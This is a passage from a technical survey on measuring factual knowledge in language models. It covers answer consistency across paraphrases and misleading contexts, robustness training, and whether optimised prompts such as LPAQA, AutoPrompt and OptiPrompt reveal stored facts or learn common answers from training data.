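| No examples | instruction-tuned | 29.3 | 19.8 | 11.5 | 26.1 |
| Same relation | base | 62.9 | 12.2 | 37.5 | −13.4 |
| Same relation | instruction-tuned | 55.8 | 7.9 | 33.4 | 19.0 |
| Same template | base | 66.2 | 2.9 | 41.6 | −9.3 |
| Same template | instruction-tuned | 59.0 | 4.4 | 36.9 | 20.6 |

Examples from the same template roughly doubled accuracy and tripled consistency. Much of the improvement is probably due to format, since worked examples mainly taught BERT what type of answer to give. The base model gave a one-word answer only 48 percent of the time without examples, compared with 93 percent with examples from the same template.

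Instruction tuning made Llama 2 7B less accurate and less consistent, but much more confident. The 13B and 70B versions showed the same pattern. The lower accuracy is surprising because the tuned 7B model was far better than the untuned one at giving one-word answers when the prompt contained no examples.

Model size made a modest difference. With examples from the same template, consistency on the five handwritten templates rose from 41.7 to 44.5 percent between the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2, and from 40.6 to 46.4 percent between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3. Without examples, accuracy fluctuated about as much for the largest Llama 2 as for the smallest.

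These scores are well below the 71 percent that the older LLaMA-65B reached on ParaRel*, but this doesn't mean that newer models are less consistent, because MyriadLAMA includes relations with several correct answers and lets a model write anything. The results for Llama 3 70B show that this lowers the score. The model was wrong on about 18 percent of queries, so at most 36 percent of template pairs can include a wrong answer. Both answers were therefore correct for at least 64 percent of pairs, yet only 46 percent of pairs counted as consistent. At least 18 percent of pairs must have produced two correct answers that did not match, such as "guitar" and "piano" for an instrument that John Lennon played.

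Examples also make the choice of template matter less. Without them, Llama 3 8B scored 34 percent on an average template and 71 percent with the best one for each relation. With examples written in the same template, the two scores were 73 and 77 percent. The share of facts it got right under at least one wording hardly changed, going from 88 to 86 percent, though that share probably includes many lucky guesses because so many wordings were tried.

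### A stable average with unstable answers

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on ordinary questions, which the models answered in their own words. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, which both came out in 2025. The questions came from four benchmarks, two of them factual. SimpleQA has short questions, often about obscure facts, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. The other two, GSM8K and MATH-500, contain math problems.

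The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase each question. They discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, then used GPT-4.1-mini and a second model to check that the meaning had stayed the same. People reviewed about 1,250 pairs of original and paraphrased questions and judged that the two had exactly the same meaning in 92 to 98 percent of cases. The researchers also turned off random sampling, so a model's answers to different wordings could not differ by chance.

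Average accuracy under the paraphrases was usually within five points of accuracy on the original questions, but an average can stay the same while many individual answers change. In the invented example below, a model answers five questions in five wordings each (1 means correct and 0 means incorrect).

| Question | Original | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
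| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Accuracy is 60 percent for every wording and for the majority result. But the model gets only question A right with every wording, and it gets every question right with at least one. For questions C and D, the result for the original wording differs from the majority result. Faghih and colleagues call the share of such questions the mismatch rate, which is 40 percent here.

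Accuracy hides these changes because gains and losses cancel out. Let $g$ be the share of questions whose answer becomes correct when the majority answer replaces the original, and $l$ the share whose answer stops being correct. Accuracy changes by $g-l$, while the mismatch rate is at least $g+l$. If $g$ and $l$ are both 10 percent, accuracy stays the same, but the answer changes on at least 20 percent of questions.

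The clearest real case is Qwen 3 1.7B on TruthfulQA. Its accuracy was 16.9 percent both on the original questions and by majority, but the two results differed on 23.1 percent of the questions. The table shows, in percent, accuracy on the original questions and the mismatch rate for some of the models.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA mismatch | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA mismatch | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K mismatch |
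|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 19.1 | 56.6 | 16.4 | 94.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 13.9 | 76.3 | 9.1 | 94.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 | 84.9 | 10.6 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 1.1 | 21.8 | 16.9 | 23.1 | 83.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4.2 | 15.0 | 65.2 | 13.7 | 94.2 | 4.1 |

On SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, an answer can be correct, incorrect or "not attempted", so the factual mismatch rates include cases where a model answers one wording wrongly and declines to answer another, as well as changes between right and wrong. The smallest Qwen 3 model got no SimpleQA questions right, so its mismatch rate of 9.1 percent must come entirely from such cases. Llama 3.1 8B looks stable on SimpleQA mainly because it declined to answer about 95 percent of the questions.

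The rates are too low in another way, because two different wrong answers get the same label and so count as a match. If a model gave Madagascar as Adriaan Pauw's birthplace for one wording and Luxembourg for another, the pair would count as an inconsistency in ParaRel but not as a mismatch. The mismatch rate therefore cannot be compared with ParaRel's consistency, even after subtracting one of them from 100.

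The mathematical answers look more stable partly because the models get most of these problems right. The advantage disappears when accuracy is similar. Qwen 3 0.6B was 62.7 percent accurate on GSM8K and had a mismatch rate of 17.7 percent, while Qwen 3 14B was 62.6 percent accurate on TruthfulQA and had a mismatch rate of 11.7 percent. The models differ greatly in size, so this comparison does not show that mathematical answers are less stable either.

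Larger Qwen 3 models were more stable on average, and letting them reason step by step before answering also helped, but neither removed the problem. Size improved stability less on SimpleQA than on GSM8K. From the 1.7B to the 32B model, the mismatch rate fell from 21.8 to 15.0 percent on SimpleQA and from 11.4 to 4.1 percent on GSM8K.

Faghih and colleagues also had models write paraphrases of a question before answering it. Six of seven models then got more SimpleQA questions right, which the researchers attribute to better access to facts the models already had. But most of these models also declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent, while its incorrect answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19 to 15 percent. GPT-4.1's accuracy on attempted questions rose from 44 to 45 percent. At least for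 GPT-3.5, the gain seems to come from answering more questions rather than from better access to facts.

### Multiple-choice questions

In a multiple-choice test, a model cannot decline to answer or give a correct answer in an unexpected form. The options can also help it guess, and their order and wording can affect the result. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) tested models on three wordings of each question, with the options in eight orders. For each question, it computed the standard deviation of the accuracies for the three wordings, which is zero if the wording makes no difference.

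On general-knowledge questions, the average standard deviation was 22 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 11 for the 70B version and 10 for the 405B version. (Choi reports these as negative logarithms, so higher scores mean more consistent models.) But he had selected the questions because Llama 3.1 8B did not handle all three wordings equally well, which makes that model look worse than it would on ordinary questions and exaggerates the benefit of scale. Comparing the 70B and 405B versions is fairer, and the larger one was barely more consistent.

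An average can also hide instability in methods for detecting what a model doesn't know. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) tests such methods on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, after small changes to the prompt. One method uses the probabilities the model gives to its answers. When the researchers reordered the answer options for Llama 3.1 70B, 96 percent of this method's decisions stayed the same. But it rejected few questions as unknown, and the questions it rejected before and after the reordering overlapped by only 55 percent. For a 1B model, the two figures were 80 and 28 percent.

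The wording of the options also matters. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of the options' texts, much as BEAR compares complete sentences. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, so both could learn the same facts. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the billion-parameter English model scored 71.6 percent and the Spanish one 66.3 percent. When the models had to write their answers, the English model scored 33.1 percent and the Spanish one 33.2 percent.

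This suggests that the five-point gap came from the test format, though writing an answer is also a harder task and might hide a real difference. To reduce the effect of wording, Janeiro and colleagues developed ParaEval, which gives each option up to six wordings and scores it by the most probable one:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_i\ \max_j\ \log P(a_i^{(j)}\mid q)$$

Here $a_i^{(j)}$ is wording $j$ of option $i$, and $q$ is the question. With this method, the gaps between models trained on the same content fell below one point.

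ParaEval also tested rewording only the correct option, which raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, and takes this as evidence that many errors come from wording rather than a lack of knowledge. But the best of six wordings can never score lower than the original, so rewording only one option favors it. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by a similar amount. ParaEval's comparison that gives every option the same number of wordings is fairer. BEAR is probably less affected, since most of its answers are names, which have few alternative wordings.

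### Wordings and contexts chosen to mislead

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write paraphrases that cause errors, whereas the paraphrases discussed so far were meant to be neutral. They rewarded it when another language model judged that a paraphrase kept the question's meaning, but a model that had answered the original correctly answered the paraphrase incorrectly.

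They tested these paraphrases on questions that each model had first answered correctly. On SimpleQuestions, which is based on database facts, GPT-5 got 9.9 percent of the questions wrong when given one paraphrase, and 26.0 percent wrong on at least one of five paraphrases. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 34.6 and 71.2 percent. GPT-5 was also much more stable than the other models on PopQA, another factual question set, where it failed on 8.3 percent of questions with one paraphrase and 17.6 percent with five.

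These figures don't estimate how often ordinary rewording causes errors. On TruthfulQA, paraphrases from an untrained model led Llama 3.1 8B to a wrong answer 34 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the trained one. The test also starts only from correct answers, so it misses cases where rewording would fix a wrong answer, and some of the original answers may have been lucky. The training also rewards paraphrases that change the meaning if the judge fails to detect the change.

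Another test keeps the question unchanged but puts misleading text before it, as Kassner and Schütze did with BERT. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly in all 30 attempts. With misleading context, accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8 percent. For example, the model correctly named Marcelo Viana as a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but switched to Jacob Palis after several other "agents" in the prompt gave that answer.

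Repeating the same question many times is therefore a poor test of how easily a model will change its answer. As with BERT, though, these failures do not show that the model lacked the fact.

Xu and colleagues think that an answer is more secure if the model also knows related facts. They wrote about eight related questions for each fact and multiplied the share of correct answers to the main question, $p_0$, by the geometric mean of the shares for the $m$ related ones:

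$$S=p_0\prod_{i=1}^{m}p_i^{1/m}$$

They took the questions with perfect scores on the main fact, ranked them by $S$, and compared the top and bottom 35 percent. When other agents in the prompt pressed for a wrong answer or discussed a misleading alternative, accuracy fell by 17.6 points for the top group and 28.8 points for the bottom group. Three other models showed similar differences. Related facts therefore give some information that repeated answers do not, though the top group's accuracy also fell considerably.

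### Training for robustness

Elazar and colleagues made BERT somewhat more consistent by penalising differences between its answers to paraphrases. Later researchers trained larger models on the paraphrases themselves. Choi trained three small models to restate a question, paraphrase it and check that their answer stayed the same before giving it. The table shows results before and after training on held-out questions from the same benchmark. The spread is the average standard deviation across wordings, in percentage points.

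| Model | Knowledge accuracy | Knowledge spread | Maths accuracy | Maths spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1 → 79.8 | 22.0 → 16.2 | 73.8 → 68.5 | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7 → 73.5 | 15.8 → 13.8 | 34.4 → 40.5 | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2 → 82.1 | 13.9 → 13.2 | 94.2 → 95.1 | 4.5 → 3.5 |

On knowledge questions, all three models became more accurate and more consistent. The results for mathematics are mixed, since Llama lost accuracy and Mistral became slightly less consistent. Llama's large gain in consistency is hard to interpret because Choi chose questions on which Llama was inconsistent, so almost any change to the model would probably make it look more consistent on them. Choi did not choose the questions based on the other two models, whose gains on knowledge questions were only 2.0 and 0.7 points.

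Xu and colleagues trained models to give the same answer in different contexts and report that this reduced the brittleness of newly learned, little-known facts by about 30 percent. They measured brittleness using misleading context, so the result does not show whether the models also became more robust to paraphrases.

Yu and colleagues provide better evidence of transfer. They trained Qwen3-8B on their difficult paraphrases of SimpleQuestions, then tested it on both SimpleQuestions and PopQA, using new paraphrases from several models. The table shows accuracy before and after training, in percent.

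| Questions | Source of test paraphrases | Average paraphrase | Right under every paraphrase | Right under at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | Hallucination-R1 | 21.2 → 26.4 | 6.1 → 16.9 | 38.3 → 35.4 |
| SimpleQuestions | DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6 → 26.3 | 5.7 → 18.3 | 42.0 → 36.0 |
| PopQA | Hallucination-R1 | 14.3 → 17.0 | 3.8 → 8.1 | 24.3 → 23.0 |
| PopQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9 → 17.9 | 6.1 → 10.6 | 26.5 → 24.5 |

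The share of questions that the model got right under every paraphrase rose in all four tests. The gain carried over to paraphrases by DeepSeek-V3, so the model had not just learned the style of its training paraphrases. The gain was smaller on PopQA than on SimpleQuestions, so it transferred only partly to a different set of questions. The table compares the model only with its untrained version, so some of the gain may come from practice at answering short factual questions, as BERT had benefited from ordinary training on similar sentences.

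Meanwhile, the share of questions the model got right under at least one paraphrase fell in every test. Yu and colleagues conclude that the training mainly makes the model more reliable on questions it could already answer, without adding much factual knowledge. The fall could mean that the model makes fewer lucky guesses because its answers vary less, or that it now consistently gives a wrong answer to some questions it used to get right under a favourable wording.

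## Optimised prompts and the facts they add

Changing one word of a template can change a model's score a lot. When Jiang and colleagues replaced "plays in ____ position" with "plays at ____ position", BERT's accuracy on that relation rose by 23 points. Since hand-written templates can be this poor, it makes sense to search for better ones. Between 2019 and 2021, three search methods raised BERT-base's score on LAMA from 31.1 to 48.6 percent without changing the model itself.

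An optimised prompt can score higher because it brings out facts that BERT had stored but the old templates missed, which is the lower-bound reading. It can also score higher because it encodes which answers are common, since all three methods choose prompts by how well they do on a training set of other facts.

### LPAQA collects templates from text and translations

To build their collection of templates, LPAQA, Jiang and colleagues started with about 950 Wikidata facts for each relation, none of them in LAMA, and looked for Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object. The words between the two names often make a usable template, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gives "[X] was born in [Y]". This method fails for "The capital of France is Paris", where only "is" stands between the names. For such sentences, a program analyses the grammar, finds the chain of words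 that links the names, and keeps everything from the first of these words to the last, which gives "capital of [X] is [Y]".

They also paraphrased templates by machine-translating them into German and back. The system produced seven German versions of each template and seven English versions of each of those, and they kept the English versions with the highest probability over both steps. For example, "[X] shares a border with [Y]" might become "[X] adjoins [Y]".

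They then ran BERT on the training facts with every candidate template and picked the most accurate one for each relation. The best single templates, chosen from LAMA's own and their paraphrases, scored 34.1 percent. A weighted combination of templates did better:

$$\text{score}(o)=\sum_i w_i\log P(o\mid t_{r,i}(s))$$

Here $t_{r,i}$ is the $i$-th template for relation $r$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to one. With weights learned from the training facts, BERT-base scored 39.6 percent. In one set of learned weights for the religion relation, "[X] who converted to [Y]" had 62 percent of the weight and "[Y] tirthankara [X]" had 19 percent. A tirthankara is a spiritual teacher in Jainism, so the second template is not a general way to ask about religion.

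Jiang and colleagues noticed that a few common answers dominate some relations, so they computed a second score that measures accuracy for each correct answer separately and then averages the results. This gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. Always giving the most common answer scores 22.0 percent on the usual measure but only 2.2 percent on the second. The single templates that raised the usual score from 31.1 to 34.1 percent left the second score unchanged at 22.8 percent, while the weighted combination raised it to 26.6 percent.

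### AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt

Jiang and colleagues also tried a search guided by the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. They abandoned it because it was unstable and often produced unnatural English. *AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) made this kind of search work by not requiring prompts to be readable.

An AutoPrompt prompt consists of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens, and the gap. At the start, every trigger is the marker that BERT uses for a hidden token. The method takes a batch of training facts and computes the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability with respect to one trigger's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. It then estimates how much each token $w$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal V$ would help in that position by multiplying the token's embedding $e_w$ by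 the gradient, and keeps the best $k$:

$$\underset{w\in\mathcal V}{\operatorname{top-}k}\;\; e_w^{\top}\,\nabla\log P(o\mid t_r(s))$$

Because this is only an estimate, the method puts each of the $k$ tokens into the prompt in turn, runs the model again and keeps the best one. It repeats this many times and returns the prompt that did best on facts held back from the search. One result for musical instruments was "[X] playingdrum concertoative electric ____".

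Shin and colleagues reported 43.3 percent on LAMA with seven triggers and 42.9 percent with five. They concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested. They had tried to prevent "cheating" in the search for triggers by banning proper nouns and any token that was a correct answer in the training facts.

OptiPrompt drops the requirement that the prompt consist of tokens at all. Zhong and colleagues presented it in the same paper that questioned the lower-bound reading. The prompt is

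$$t_r=[X]\,[V]_1\,[V]_2\cdots[V]_m\,\_\_\_\_$$

where each $[V]_i$ is a vector of 768 numbers for BERT-base. The vectors can start from random values or from the embeddings of the words in LAMA's template. With BERT's own weights fixed, the method adjusts the vectors by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathcal L_r=-\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(s,o)\in D_r}\log P(o\mid t_r(s))$$

where $D_r$ is the set of training facts for relation $r$. There are 800 of these per relation, plus 200 for choosing settings. If the correct answers to two facts have probabilities of 10 and 50 percent, the loss is $(2.30+0.69)/2\approx1.50$. The loss falls if the prompt helps BERT find the right object for each subject. It also falls if the prompt makes "French" more likely for everyone in a relation where most people speak French.

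The table shows P@1, in percent, for BERT-base on LAMA's T-REx facts. The AutoPrompt score is slightly lower than the published one, probably because Zhong and colleagues used LAMA's own vocabulary.

| Prompt | All 41 relations | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA's template | 31.1 | 68.0 | 32.4 | 24.7 |
| LPAQA, best single template | 34.1 | 65.0 | 35.9 | 27.9 |
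| AutoPrompt, five tokens | 42.2 | 58.0 | 46.5 | 34.0 |
| OptiPrompt, started from LAMA's template | 48.6 | 59.6 | 54.1 | 40.1 |

All three methods did worse than LAMA's template on the one-to-one relations, which are about capitals and have no single common answer. Zhong and colleagues suspect that very few prompts work well for capitals and that the search misses them. For place of birth, the relation in the Dante query, LAMA's "was born in" scored 21.1 percent and OptiPrompt 20.6. The largest gains were on relations such as musical genre (from 0.8 to 63.6 percent) and continent (from 25.4 to 86.3 percent). More than half of the correct answers for genre are "jazz", and most of those for continent are "Antarctica".

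### Predicting LAMA's facts without a language model

To find out how much the training facts alone give away, Zhong and colleagues fitted two simple programs to them. The first always gives the relation's most common object in the training facts and scores 17.3 percent on LAMA. (The 22.0 percent of LAMA's own baseline is higher because that baseline uses the most common object in the test.)

The second is a Naive Bayes classifier, which also uses the words $w_i$ in the subject's name:

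$$\hat o=\arg\max_o\;P(o\mid r)\prod_i P(w_i\mid o)$$

The first factor is how common the object is, and the others are how often each word appears in the names of subjects with that object. The program adds one to every count so that a word it has never seen with an object does not reduce the product to zero. It scores 24.6 percent, only 6.5 points below BERT-base with LAMA's templates. It gets 62 percent of manufacturers right because names such as "Chevrolet Impala" include the manufacturer. It also gets 60 percent right on membership of organisations, by learning that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

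So the training facts contain patterns that predict facts about other subjects. This alone does not show that a prompt can use them, since five tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000 can hold little information. But favouring one common answer takes very little information.

### Prompts for a network with no facts in it

Zhong and colleagues tested whether optimised prompts add facts by optimising prompts for networks that could not have learned any. Their random-model control gives every weight of BERT-base a new random value, so any correct answer must come from the facts used to optimise the prompt. This control may underestimate what a prompt can learn, because optimising a prompt for such a network is hard. They therefore added a random-embeddings control, which randomises only the token vectors and leaves the layers above unchanged.

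They also trained all the weights of the random networks on the same facts to see how much a more flexible method could learn. The paper lists the results for each relation, and the table shows the averages in percent.

| Method | Trained BERT-base | Random embeddings | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 20.3 | 16.6 |
| Training all the weights | – | 25.8 | 21.0 |

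With OptiPrompt, a random network that contains no facts still gets about one fact in six right. Nearly all of these correct answers are the most common object of the relation. Languages spoken are an exception. The network answers "English" for some people and "French" for others and is right 25 percent of the time, and the most common answer accounts for only 7 of those 25 percentage points.

AutoPrompt gets no correct answers from the random model, but its prompts can still add facts. For six relations, they make the trained BERT give the most common training object more than 95 percent of the time. The prompt for positions that people have held is "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated ____", and BERT answers "bishop" for every subject in the test. This scores 27.2 percent, the share of subjects who were bishops, while LAMA's template scores 8.0 percent. The ban on proper nouns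 and correct answers in prompts did not prevent this, since "consecrated" is neither.

Even an ordinary-looking template can have this effect. When LPAQA changed LAMA's "[X] has the position of ____" to "[X] has the position of a ____", the share of queries that BERT answered with "bishop" rose from 9.5 to 50.9 percent.

### Facts that the training data predict, and the rest

Zhong and colleagues next divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. They counted a fact as easy if it could be predicted by the Naive Bayes classifier or by either of the two random networks with all their weights trained, and hard otherwise. These three models had learned only from the training facts. The table shows BERT-base's accuracy in percent, with gains over LAMA's template in percentage points.

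| Prompt | Easy (10,546 facts) | Gain | Hard (23,493 facts) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA's template | 41.5 | – | 24.3 | – |
| LPAQA | 47.0 | 5.5 | 25.6 | 1.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 2.4 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 34.1 | 33.0 | 8.7 |

AutoPrompt raises accuracy about eleven times as much on the easy facts as on the hard ones, and OptiPrompt about four times as much. There are more than twice as many hard facts as easy ones, but the easy facts still account for about four in five of the correct answers that AutoPrompt adds and about two in three of those that OptiPrompt adds.

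Positions in team sports are the clearest case. LAMA's template gets 0.5 percent of these right, and AutoPrompt gets 41.7 percent. AutoPrompt got all 397 easy facts right and none of the 555 hard ones. With its prompt, BERT answers "midfielder" for almost everyone, so the improvement doesn't show that BERT knows individual players' positions. Shin and colleagues cite this relation as a success for AutoPrompt, because LAMA's "plays in ____ position" is vague and their prompt contains sports words.

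A prompt can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on the hard facts. On facts about native languages, AutoPrompt raised overall accuracy from 72.2 to 79.7 percent, but accuracy on the hard facts fell from 64.4 to 48.9 percent.

OptiPrompt's 8.7 points on the hard facts look more like recall. But "hard" means only that three models failed to predict the fact, and Zhong and colleagues note that other patterns in the training data might predict it. A prompt for the trained BERT can also use associations that the random networks lack. For example, with LAMA's template, BERT predicted that the Canadian prime minister William Lyon Mackenzie King used to work in "Canada", while with OptiPrompt it correctly predicted "Ottawa". BERT may have stored where he worked, or it may have linked him only to Canada, in which case a prompt that favours capitals would be enough to produce "Ottawa".

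Some of the gain on hard facts comes from repairing bad templates. LAMA's citizenship template calls for "Japanese" when the expected answer is "Japan", and BERT got none of the relation's 749 hard facts right with it. With AutoPrompt's prompt, BERT got 43 percent of them right. This one relation out of 41 accounts for over two-fifths of AutoPrompt's 2.4-point gain on hard facts. The improvement is real because the old template was at fault, but BERT may still have guessed many of the countries from people's names.

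The split can also make a prompt look worse at recall than it is. Few hard facts have the relation's most common object as their answer, so a prompt that pushes BERT towards that object makes it miss hard facts it might otherwise have got right. BERT has also stored some of the easy facts, since a fact can be both predictable and known.

### Prompts that match the answers in the test

Cao and colleagues looked for the reason in the prompt-only distribution, the probabilities that BERT gives to answers when the prompt omits the subject. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between BERT-large's prompt-only distribution and the distribution of correct answers in LAMA. The divergence averaged 12.3 for LAMA's templates, 10.4 for mined ones and 10.3 for AutoPrompt's. Scores were higher where the divergence was lower, at 30.4, 39.5 and 40.4 percent respectively. Three averages are weak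 evidence, but their examples from single relations show the same pattern much more strongly.

| Relation | LAMA's template | Score | Divergence | Mined template | Score | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work location | used to work in | 11.0 | 19.1 | was born in | 40.3 | 2.2 |
| Citizenship | is ____ citizen | 0.0 | 24.7 | returned to | 43.6 | 6.3 |
| Type of thing | is a | 30.2 | 23.0 | is a small | 52.6 | 14.0 |

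BERT-large was best at naming the city where someone worked when it was given a prompt about where they were born. A person's birthplace and workplace are sometimes the same city, and the cities that BERT tends to predict after "was born in" are often the ones where people in the test worked. The correct answers are therefore not evidence that BERT had stored anyone's workplace. Cao and colleagues conclude that better prompts fit the test's answers more closely but are no more effective at retrieving facts.

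However, the divergence can be low either because the prompt-only distribution favours the right cities or merely because it favours cities. A clearly worded question would also make the model favour cities, and that would not be overfitting. When Cao and colleagues put worked examples before the work-location query, the share of BERT-large's answers that were cities rose by 71 points and its score rose by 26. LAMA's template had therefore mostly produced answers of the wrong type, and part of the benefit of "was born in" must be that it calls for a place.

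### Taking the preference away

Limiting the candidates to answers of the right type removes that part of the benefit. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, tested the four kinds of prompt this way on BERT-base, using LAMA and WIKI-UNI, where every answer within a relation is correct equally often. The last column shows the LAMA score from always giving the model's top answer when the prompt has no subject. All numbers are percentages.

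| Prompt | LAMA | WIKI-UNI | Favoured answer only, LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA's template | 37.1 | 20.0 | 5.2 |
| LPAQA | 38.1 | 19.7 | 6.4 |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9 | 20.6 | 13.5 |
| OptiPrompt | 49.4 | 23.1 | 16.5 |

On LAMA, OptiPrompt is 12.3 points better than the hand-written template and AutoPrompt is 6.8 points better. On WIKI-UNI, these advantages shrink to 3.1 and 0.6 points. On LAMA-UHN, which leaves out subjects with revealing names but still has common answers, OptiPrompt's advantage is only 0.1 points smaller than on LAMA. Together, these results are strong evidence that most of the improvement depends on common answers. However, WIKI-UNI's subjects may be less well known, so there may also be fewer facts for a good prompt to recover.

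Xu and colleagues then tried to remove the preference from the model's answers. They run BERT once with the subject and once without it, and subtract the second hidden state at the gap from the first. BERT computes its raw scores by multiplying this hidden state by a matrix, so, apart from the fixed offset, the subtraction ranks answers by

$$\log P(o\mid t_r(s))-\log P(o\mid t_r(\varnothing))$$

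which is how much the subject raises the probability of each answer. For LAMA's religion template, BERT-base gives "Christian" about 90 percent without any subject. Suppose that it gives "Muslim" 5 percent, and that with "Albanians" as the subject the two change to 60 and 30 percent. "Christian" still comes first, but the subject has made "Muslim" six times as likely and "Christian" a third less likely. After the subtraction, "Muslim" wins. BERT did in fact change its answer for Albanians from "Christian" to "Muslim", the expected one, and its answer for the ice hockey player Tuukka Rask from "forward" to "goaltender".

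On the skewed benchmarks, all four kinds of prompt scored lower after this correction, by up to 16.7 points. Hand-written templates then did about as well as LPAQA and AutoPrompt, or better, and only OptiPrompt still did better than the templates. The correction may go too far, since a common religion is a reasonable guess when a model lacks clear information about someone's religion, but such guesses should not earn credit in a test of stored facts.

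In one experiment, however, reducing a learned prompt's bias towards particular answers barely lowered its score. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, studied P-tuning, which learns vectors much as OptiPrompt does. They measured how evenly BERT-base spreads probability over its ten most likely answers when the prompt has no subject. The measure is 2.30 when all ten are equally likely, and it was 2.08 for LAMA's templates and 1.75 for P-tuning. They then removed training facts so that each relation's two most common objects appeared only as often as the third. The measure for P-tuning rose to 1.92, but its score on LAMA fell only from 49.4 to 48.8 percent.

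The paper's own method, MeCoD, adds two terms to the training loss. One rewards prompts that give likely objects equal probability when the subject is missing. The other pushes BERT's hidden state at the gap towards the correct object and away from the favoured ones. The measure rose to 2.14, above that of LAMA's templates, and the score rose to 50.4 percent. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that high scores come entirely from a strong preference for one answer.

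It also does not establish that the gain comes from recall. A prompt that raises the probability of ten common answers equally still has an advantage over one that raises the probability of the wrong words. MeCoD's prompts can also still learn links between names and answers. Prefix-tuning, another method, adds learned vectors to LAMA's templates, and its score fell by 5.2 points when Wang and colleagues cut down the common objects. *UniArk* (2024) traces the problem to the objective of fact probing itself, where it identifies the probability of an object given only the template as one of two sources of bias.

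### Optimised prompts without the lower bound

A better prompt reduces the number of stored facts that the test misses, but the controls show that it also increases the number of correct guesses. Both effects raise the score, but Jiang and colleagues and Shin and colleagues assumed that only the first occurred. OptiPrompt's score of 48.6 percent is therefore not a lower bound on what BERT-base has stored, and its 17.5-point gain over the manual templates does not mean that BERT knows that much more of LAMA than the templates revealed.

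Subtracting the random-model score, which leaves 32.0 percent, does not fix this. It counts every fact that the random network gets right as one that BERT does not know, although BERT may well have learned that some of those people speak French. It also fails to remove correct answers that come from patterns a prompt can use only in the trained model. Linear probes have the same problem, because they also learn from labelled facts.

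Optimised prompts are more useful for comparing models. A fixed template may suit one model better than another, and a low score is then weak evidence of what the second model has stored. Zhong and colleagues ran their prompt search separately on each model, using facts whose objects are single tokens in every model's vocabulary. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | LAMA's template | OptiPrompt | OptiPrompt, random model |
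|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 30.6 | 50.8 | 19.9 |
| BERT-large | 32.2 | 52.7 | 19.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23.6 | 47.8 | 19.6 |
| ALBERT | 27.4 | 44.6 | 16.9 |

BERT-large does better than BERT-base with OptiPrompt but slightly worse in the control, so it does not seem to be simply better at picking up patterns from training facts. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT-large has stored 1 or 2 percent more of LAMA's facts. RoBERTa-large is 8.6 points behind BERT-large with LAMA's template but 4.9 points behind with OptiPrompt, so the template probably made RoBERTa look worse than it is. These comparisons seem sound as long as the differences in the control are small. A fair test of a new prompt method should therefore include a random network and a set of facts with balanced answers.

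In their survey, Youssef and colleagues still considered it unclear whether optimised prompts improve scores by adding new knowledge. They recommend considering both the distribution of facts in the test and the model's training text, because a prompt may also work better when it resembles that text.

### Prompt search and causal models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from BERT and related models. Shin and colleagues point out that AutoPrompt would also work on causal models if the blank came at the end. But AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt both need gradients, so researchers cannot use them on a model available only through a company's interface.

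Youssef and colleagues describe a way to correct for a prompt's bias towards certain words without using gradients. They give GPT-3 a neutral input such as "NA was born in ____", estimate the bias from its answers, and adjust the probabilities accordingly. This improved fact retrieval and made the results vary less between prompts.

Newer causal models may also need less prompt search, because examples in the prompt can show them what kind of answer to give. In *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, the best template for each relation did only slightly better than an average one when Llama 3 8B was also given examples in the same template.

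## Reading facts from a model's internal representations

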